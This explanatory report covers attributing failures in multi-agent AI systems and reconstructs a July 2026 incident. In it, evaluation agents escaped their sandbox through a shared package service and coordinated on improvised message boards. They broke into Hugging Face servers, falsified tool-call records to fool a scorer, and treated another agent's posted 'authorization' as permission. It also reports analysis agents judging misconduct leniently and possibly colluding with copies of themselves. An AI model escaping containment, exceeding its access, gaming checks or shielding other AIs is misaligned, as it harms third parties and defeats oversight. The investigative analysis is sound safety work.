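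Sometimes the fault is in how the developer organised the team. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST researchers' warning that even capable individuals can fail catastrophically in a badly structured organisation. In the sepsis experiment, no coding agent had the job of testing the finished program, but failure attribution would still have had to name one of the agents.

A MAST label doesn't show where a problem began either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When, and trace each failure to its origin. In 44 runs, an agent had checked the work incorrectly, but those failures had five kinds of origin, including invented facts, misread observations and a task description garbled before it reached the agents.

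### How reliable are the labels?

Accuracy measures how often software matches the benchmark's label, but experts often disagree about what that label should be. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures, and measured how well their annotators agreed before discussing the cases. Agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that analysts can reasonably disagree, and its benchmark combines several people's judgements.

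Benchmarks also define the responsible step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent meant to catch such errors approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the invention, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's definition, the responsible step is the second agent's approval, because the team could still have recovered until then. Software that gives the same answer on both benchmarks will therefore be scored wrong on at least one.

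Wang and colleagues compared the error origins that Claude found in 88 Who&When runs with the human labels. The two matched in 40 runs. Claude chose a later step in 11 and an earlier step in 37, often because a plan already contained the mistaken assumption that a later step acted on. Some differences are legitimate because Claude was looking for the origin of the error, while the human labels mark the decisive step. The researchers also had no second human reading to check Claude's against.

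Using a simple text search, they found a more serious problem. In 26 of Magentic-One's 58 logs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the label attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but the label omits the crash, which an investigator would want to know about.

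Some runs have no decisive error. The database vote, for example, has none if A, B and C approved independently. If only A and C had approved, A's vote would count as the decisive error under the definition, but only because A voted first. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs they studied.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes reporting sets of repairs instead of one step. For three independent approvals, the smallest sets would be A and B, A and C, or B and C. For two approvals, they would be just A or just C. Unlike a ranked list of suspected steps, these sets show which corrections work alone and which work only together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run for a similar reason.

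### Missing inputs and false statements

Who&When logs contain what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from these logs. To measure the effect of missing information, they gave an AI agent the complete TraceElephant records and then removed parts of them. With the complete records, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the agents raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

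Existing benchmarks contain some false statements by agents. In 25 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the failure began when an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never made. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent checking gyms noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

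*TRACE* (2026) plants false information in the documents that agents read. In one example, a payment policy gives a limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000, so an agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. This tests whether software can trace an error to a bad source, but the log still accurately records what the agent read and did.

Investigators may have to work from a false log, like the July transcripts with spoofed tool results. Who&When, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant don't test how well software handles such logs, because their labels are based on the assumption that the recorded actions happened. A test could start with runs whose decisive step is known, delete some tool calls from the log or add a false report of a check, and measure how often the software changes its answer.

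### Debugging and findings after serious harm

A developer can benefit from attribution that is often wrong. If the software names the wrong step, the developer loses some time and looks elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fed AgenTracer's explanations back to agent teams over three rounds of attempts and report performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the written skills that agents follow, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same process without DeFA.

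A shortlist helps more than a single answer. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the labelled step first in 37.5% of cases and among its top three in 77.8%. These logs average about nine steps, so three guesses cover a third of a typical log. An investigator with a log of several hundred steps would need a much longer list to have the same chance of including the right step.

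A finding after serious harm needs stronger support, because people may use it to decide whether to withdraw a system, pay compensation or change a safety rule. DeFA named the correct step in 52.7% of 184 runs and the wrong step in the other 87. A 72.3% success rate at naming the agent isn't the probability that the software is right about a particular incident, which may be very different from the benchmark.

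Most of the tested failures were wrong or missing answers to questions. Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of their runs no agent had changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the results are weak evidence about incidents in which agents damage other people's property. An investigator can still use the software's suggestions to decide what to read, then check each one against independent records and multiple reruns.

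Attribution software can also choose only from the steps in the log. In the vote, it might correctly name A's false note. It could not name the developer's decision to require two approvals instead of three, because no agent took that step.

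## How was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident reconstructed?

Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so investigators could not explain it by naming one agent and one step. Three groups worked from different records, and the public account changed several times in six weeks.

### The events

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI says it had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things.

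Since the spring, agents had been misusing Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and by the end of May some agents had reached the internet through the service. Their traffic caused Artifactory to fail on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the notes. It resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.

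On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and it posted them for the others. On 11 July agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read secrets from its servers and then run their own commands there. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led the company to stop the evaluation.

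### How the public account changed

| Date in 2026 | Account | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | An unidentified system of AI agents had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI's admission | The agents were OpenAI's and had been taking a test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | The detailed sequence of the intrusion |
| August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had used message boards since May and had gone on attacking OpenAI's systems after 13 July |
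| 26 August | Reports from OpenAI and METR | How many agents took part, how they worked together and what they wrote in their reasoning |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an "autonomous agent framework" and said the company did not know which model powered it. The model might have been a commercial one with its restrictions bypassed, or one that anyone could download. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but could not tell from those logs which model was used or what task it had.

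OpenAI did not yet know of its connection to the break-in either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July did not show the connection. OpenAI's responders found it on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Because the two companies had kept their records separately, these matches were strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

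The admission left much unexplained. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that people in the industry wanted to know, among other things, how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Like an agent's account of its own actions, a developer's account of its own incident is a self-report, so outsiders have reason to check it against other records.

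Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July allowed some of that checking by adding counts of the attackers' actions and more detail on what they had reached. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's account changed because its evidence did, and that its first notice was suitably cautious. He also warns against reading too much into its negative findings. For example, some data may have left even if the logs a company reviewed show no bulk copying.

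The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 28 July that OpenAI had still not explained how its agents had escaped. A month later, he found that OpenAI's written report mostly repeated its Black Hat talk. He considered the biggest revelation to be the finding in METR's report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### What each group could see

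| Investigators | Main records | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged actions on its own systems | The agents' task, reasoning and messages to each other |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, network alerts, Artifactory's storage and the files agents had put on outside services | Hugging Face's internal logs, except for what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | A copy of the message board, about 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | Anything OpenAI did not supply |

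The outside team consisted of two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied several additional datasets, but they couldn't search its systems themselves. They relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in.

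The volume of text also limited the reconstruction. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of Artifactory held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. METR pieced together 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but opened far fewer. Analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made errors of their own, but the team had to rely on them for most of the reading. The figure of 700 attackers, for instance, comes from a language model that searched every transcript for activity that served the attack.

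### Finding out which transcripts were missing

The transcripts alone couldn't show whether any were missing, so METR checked them against the message board, which OpenAI had copied separately. Every message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript. METR drew messages at random and looked for the actions that posted them. The share it could match is an estimate of how complete the transcripts were.

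OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On the second visit the team sampled 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team traced only three of those to their authors in these early sets. Three matches out of 15 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and matched 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for authors that the search had missed.

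The team had been studying the attack without most of the attackers' transcripts. As a result, it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, and it had mistaken a recurring word in messages for the name of a project phase. The word was usually the name of one agent, a major organiser of the others' work.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, which returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300. The team sampled another 100 messages and had an analysis agent search for the author of each:

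| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR's more detailed breakdown lists seven cases in the middle row, not six, so METR may have counted one twice. Some of these messages were sent up to three and a half hours after the author's transcript ended, so OpenAI's copy of the transcript had probably been cut short. Two came from periods that a container reset had wiped.

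From this sample, METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the board's relevant messages. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6%. METR puts the share of activity it could read lower, at a bit over 90%, because of the missing stretches. A separate calculation suggested that resets had wiped 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The team's first figure was 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it.

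The test starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. METR found the estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

### Working out when each action took place

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that recovering them all would have taken too long and too much computing power. But agents often came across the real time while they worked, for example by asking the computer for the date or receiving a web page stamped with the current time. METR used those moments as fixed points and spaced the other entries evenly between them. If an agent saw the time t₀, then saw the time t₁ after n more entries, the estimated time of entry k is

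$$t_k = t_0 + \frac{k}{n}\,(t_1 - t_0)$$

Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00, and 20 entries later saw that it was 10:10. The method allots 30 seconds to each entry and dates the fifth to 10:02:30. If the second entry was a command that ran for eight minutes, that estimate is several minutes too early.

To measure such errors, the team hid one known time, estimated it from the others and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times come in clusters, so most trials had another known time close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. METR still expects errors of hours in stretches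 with few fixed points and near the start or end of a run.

One such error may explain an impossible sequence that the team's search found, in which an agent seemed to have falsified a tool result before the message board existed. METR now thinks that either the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering. When one agent had read another's message, the team could work out the order without clock times.

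OpenAI's chronology, published the same day, agrees with METR's on several important events. For example, OpenAI dates the first disclosure of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and METR dates it to around 04:40. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two chronologies were independent, because METR took some details from OpenAI's timeline.

The two reports differ on other points. OpenAI dates the first entry on the rebuilt message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR says that an agent founded the main board at about 23:00. Both may be right, because METR found that the founder had learned how to create entries about seven hours before it wrote one as a message, and OpenAI may have dated the first test entry. The reports are harder to reconcile on how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. METR says it found two working ones, while OpenAI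 says it found 14, and neither explains the difference.

### Records that the agents falsified

Agents began early to run small tests in which they falsified tool-call records, and at least 96 transcripts contain such tests. Their aim was to make a cheat look legitimate to the automated scorer, and at least 30 agents had altered some output by the end of 9 July.

The team did not discover the falsified records until its third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and METR ran a dedicated search only after following up on other findings. That search still missed a test by the board's founder. Estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering also depended on the search, with at least 20% of agents counted under a strict definition and about 50% under looser ones.

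OpenAI says in its August report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR says in its own August report that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts it received, and guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have used similar transcripts. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different log, or its investigators may have missed the cases METR found. Comparing one affected run in both sets of logs would show which explanation is right, but neither report does this.

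Agents could also have made better forgeries that nobody noticed. METR doubts this because it saw no intermediate attempts, which agents would probably have made on the way from crude tests to a forgery that left no trace. This argument is reasonable for the week METR studied but weaker for 13 to 19 July, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems and METR had no transcripts.

### Where the agents' own accounts were wrong

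When other agents began to post on the message board, the agent that had founded it wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR traced the posts and found that the others had come across the founder's entries and copied the method. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. The founder was partly right, though, because a few agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier without the founder's knowledge.

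Tracing could also show when two agents had the same idea independently. On 9 July an agent created a directory as a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent also created a mailbox, and its reasoning text shows it working out the idea for itself because the main list of messages had grown too long. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. From the directory names alone, the idea would have seemed to spread from the first mailbox.

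The agents' largest error was believing that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, says that they had a universal cheat within four hours. They could have submitted the resulting answers and passed, but they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

Smaller errors could mislead an investigator too. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, one agent concluded that a service it could no longer access was probably overloaded. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted permission with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that "authorization" had arrived. Someone reading only the first agent's transcript might have thought a person had approved the action.

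### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR concluded that the models broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July and label every reason those agents gave. Early accounts had given a simple motive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, said the models had broken in to steal the answers to their test.

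| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

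The analysis agent judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and that solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. The team did not check these labels closely and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver. But it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. If METR is right, a developer could remove much of the motive by telling agents truthfully how it will score them, though this would not stop them from looking for solutions online.

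### Weighing the causes

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Compared with one of the other 700, an unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The factor of 47 may partly reflect how long agents worked, as well as whether their tasks were impossible. Agents with hard tasks tend to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort joined the board more often. An unsolvable task also wasn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

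Training to collaborate is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to creating their own channels. In one of the research model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed fairly level. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also rose, and some of them earned rewards. But other changes during the training run could have caused these increases, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that never used the collaboration tool. METR's remit did not include whether collaboration training was a cause.

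The agents could communicate through storage they shared. OpenAI unintentionally tested whether they needed their original message board when it wiped the board on 6 July and blocked the known route to administrator access. Two days later, agents had a new board, built differently. So the old board was not essential, but a shared service that agents could write to may have been. The storage also outlasted the agents that first used it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access.

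The evidence on disabled safeguards comes from experiments in which OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and system prompt it uses for customers. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is the closest anyone has come to testing one of the rival causes directly. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It had shut down the research model by 25 July, so it may have tested a different one. It also doesn't say whether the agents in the experiments had a message board full of encouragement from other agents, as the agents in July did.

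OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of reasoning text to these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, having used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated such warnings contributed to the incident. None of the agents alerted a human, although METR found between three and six that considered doing so.

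OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events, but its chronology makes the combination look less rare. More than a fifth of the tasks were unsolved, agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they rebuilt one within two days of losing it. Incidents of this general kind are not unique to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

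Several of these may have been but-for causes, so a developer would do better to look for the remedy most likely to last than to try to identify one "real" cause. Clearing the message board was a poor remedy by that standard, because the agents undid it in two days.

### Coordinated agents or ordinary security failures?

Commentators and investigators disagree about how much to stress the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the agents may have achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them could have alone. METR agrees that they reached milestones a lone agent probably could not have. For example, some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, which helped only the agents that were still running. Discoveries also spread quickly on the board. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face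 server, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Dubach considers it weak to explain the incident by the model alone, because the model is surrounded by security, tools, identity systems and other software. Much of the record fits that view. Users had left credentials exposed on the internet, OpenAI had given many test environments the same login, and a service with undiscovered flaws connected supposedly isolated agents to the outside. A human attacker could have exploited all of these weaknesses.

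The coordination was also patchier than it looks from the numbers. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. A few agents made the discoveries that made access to Hugging Face possible, and hundreds then joined in. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample cited an assignment or a division of labour. METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

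On this evidence, security failures explain how the agents could escape their environment and break into another, and the message board explains why so many joined so fast. Nobody has published a test of whether the board was necessary. Such a test would give similar agents the same security flaws to exploit and the same amount of computing, but no way to communicate.

The agents' vocabulary makes their coordination sound more human than the evidence requires. The words "swarm" and "collective" come from their own messages and reasoning. METR calls agents altruistic when they risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In one well-documented case, an agent announced a dangerous test on the board, and its transcript ends just after the test. In another, an agent wrote that it would honour a promise to sacrifice its run, but METR did not confirm that it did.

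Some of these agents also thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task by improper means and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its prospects might already be close to zero. An investigator can report that an agent risked its run, and what it wrote beforehand, without deciding whether it cared about the other agents.

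### Limits of scope, access and redaction

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions, including one at OpenAI's request about whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The outside team therefore could not judge several of the causes that OpenAI names. It saw only one transcript from the period before 6 July.

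Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed about whether this was adequate. One argued that such a method would fail catastrophically in a more serious case. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first data proved insufficient. The final set of transcripts was much better than the first, which supports the second commenter's point, but the first commenter's worry remains because OpenAI was free to refuse.

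OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the rest appear as paraphrases. It also removed details of how the research model was trained and how often containers reset. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise, but outsiders can't verify this.

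METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also worried that its report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. METR says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The team could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. While the model remains unavailable, nobody can rerun the same test on it with solvable tasks, separate storage or a different system prompt to see which change would have kept it away from Hugging Face.

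## Can AI systems be trusted to investigate other AI systems?

Much of what the outside investigators learned about the July incident came from AI agents that read the transcripts for them. These analysis agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

### Why people could not read the record themselves

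The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, more than 30 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

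Hugging Face's analysis agents read a log of more than 17,000 actions, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours when it would usually take days, but its disclosure gives no error rate.

Safety filters interfered with both investigations. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. OpenAI's filters also hindered METR's work until OpenAI gave the team access without them. Investigators who rely on a developer's hosted model may therefore need the developer's permission to analyse an attack.

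### How the team used analysis agents

The main method was the classifier sweep, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Each worked roughly as follows:

1. The model read a transcript one context window at a time and listed the most relevant entries, if there were any.
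2. It explained each entry, assigned it to a subcategory and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
4. That agent wrote up its conclusions and the most notable cases. The investigators then read selected passages for themselves.

Some analysis agents managed large trees of sub-agents, so a finding could pass through several models before a person saw it.

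By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in all, and its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the team didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, those on large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

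### What went wrong

While drafting a figure, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

An analysis agent traced only three of the first 15 attack-related messages to their authors. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages it could have traced. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its agents' errors.

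The analysis agents were also too charitable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent described the code change that a July agent had submitted to Hugging Face as "isolated diagnostics", without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then had another analysis agent, running on the same model, review the case. It replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent under investigation might have believed that the repository's owner had too. But the other agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, so the second review made the account more lenient without making it more accurate.

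This bias is hard to correct because a charitable reading can be right. When another July agent wrote that a different method would be "less suspicious", an analysis agent argued that the July agent had an automated filter in mind, not a person. To judge whether that reading is right, an investigator has to read the surrounding text, which the analysis agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

METR also worries that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the July agents were. The investigators got much of their evidence for coordination from these summaries, so any exaggeration would affect the dispute over whether the incident was mainly a feat of coordination or a set of ordinary security failures.

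### The analysis model had taken part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set, so the team was asking the model to report on misconduct by its own copies, among other agents. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied in its analysis. It also says that reading about agents helping each other might have made the model more likely to collude. The team noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

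A model could also mislead investigators about its copies without intending to. If training has taught it to treat another agent's approval as permission, it may make that mistake when reading a transcript as well as when acting. This would fit the second review of the code change, but nobody has tested it.

The conflict matters most for findings that something did not happen. An investigator can check a reported deceptive act by looking up the cited entry, but when an analysis agent reports no deception, the investigator has to trust its judgement about everything it didn't flag. The report attaches this warning to METR's finding that the July agents rarely tried to hide from humans. OpenAI researchers told the team that their own monitoring had also found nothing notable, but that work was unfinished.

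### A model judge that believed agents too often

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured similar leniency in the language model that judged the harder claims in their study of coding agents' reports. To check the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **Human: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
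| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The two agreed on the 29 claims that both accepted and the 26 that both rejected:

$$\frac{29 + 26}{99} = 0.556$$

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two judges who accepted 36 and 66 of the claims at random would agree on about 45.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185$$

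When the model and the human coder disagreed, the model had usually accepted the agent's claim. It accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only seven that the human accepted. By the human's standard, more than half of the model's 66 approvals were wrong. That share doesn't apply to agents' claims in general, because the sample excluded claims that the rules could settle.

Across the whole study, the model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from that figure, which they consider a lower bound because the model was lenient. Human judgement wasn't straightforward either. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, humans chose it for 77% of their verdicts.

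The study also used a language model to extract planned actions from agents' prose, but that step passed its check, with an F1 score of 0.814 against a threshold of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. In this study, at least, a model was better at finding what an agent had written than at deciding whether the evidence supported it. Model checkers aren't always lenient, though. The FaithDetector checker agreed with human labels far more often on its own set of reports.

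### Lessons from ordinary software failures

Engineers also use language models to find out why ordinary software fails, where the true cause is often easier to confirm than in an AI incident. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes learning at 10pm that about 44 tests weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a setting that morning. The engineer would once have expected to spend an hour investigating and fixing the problem.

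*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk by Alex Palcuie, gives a more mixed account. Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude service running, calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. It found about 200 accounts sending them, and then about 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud, but Palcuie says he would have treated it as an ordinary bug.

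Claude did worse at working out causes. The service caches some of its computations and has to redo them when it loses the cache, so the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude kept concluding that demand had risen and the service needed more servers, when the extra requests were an effect of the failure. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions can prevent this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in other situations. An analysis agent could make the same error with a message board by treating a burst of messages as the cause of the attack that prompted them.

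These examples come from one engineer, but agents also fall short on tests with known answers. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), developed with IBM, tests whether agents can identify the components responsible for a failure. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 47%. Models released since then may do better.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated how AI models investigated failures as well as the answers they reached. They created 754 faults in two test applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and saved a snapshot of each failure for eleven models to investigate. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best scores were 78% for the shop and 68% for the ticket service.

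GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 68% of the shop's faults, but in nearly half of those diagnoses (33.1% of all cases) it hadn't collected all the evidence needed to confirm the cause. In one fault, a routing rule looked for servers with two labels, but the servers had only one of them. A model could guess the cause from the rule without checking the servers' labels. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, also found a large share of correct answers to be ungrounded.

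Automatic scoring can hide wrong answers too. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model noted that file uploads were failing but blamed a generic backend problem instead of a change to a load balancer's settings. It still scored highly, partly because it had described the symptom accurately. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that scoring a diagnosis by its similarity to a reference answer can mask errors. Investigators who use software to grade an analysis agent's conclusions could be misled in the same way.

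### Checks and how far researchers have tested them

The 99 hand-coded claims show that people can expose an unreliable judge by reading a modest random sample. Such samples are much worse for finding rare behaviour. If five of 1,300 transcripts contained a serious deception, a random sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. METR also found spot checks difficult because individual messages made little sense out of context. Readers also need expertise, and Palcuie worries that engineers will lose it if AI handles the easier incidents.

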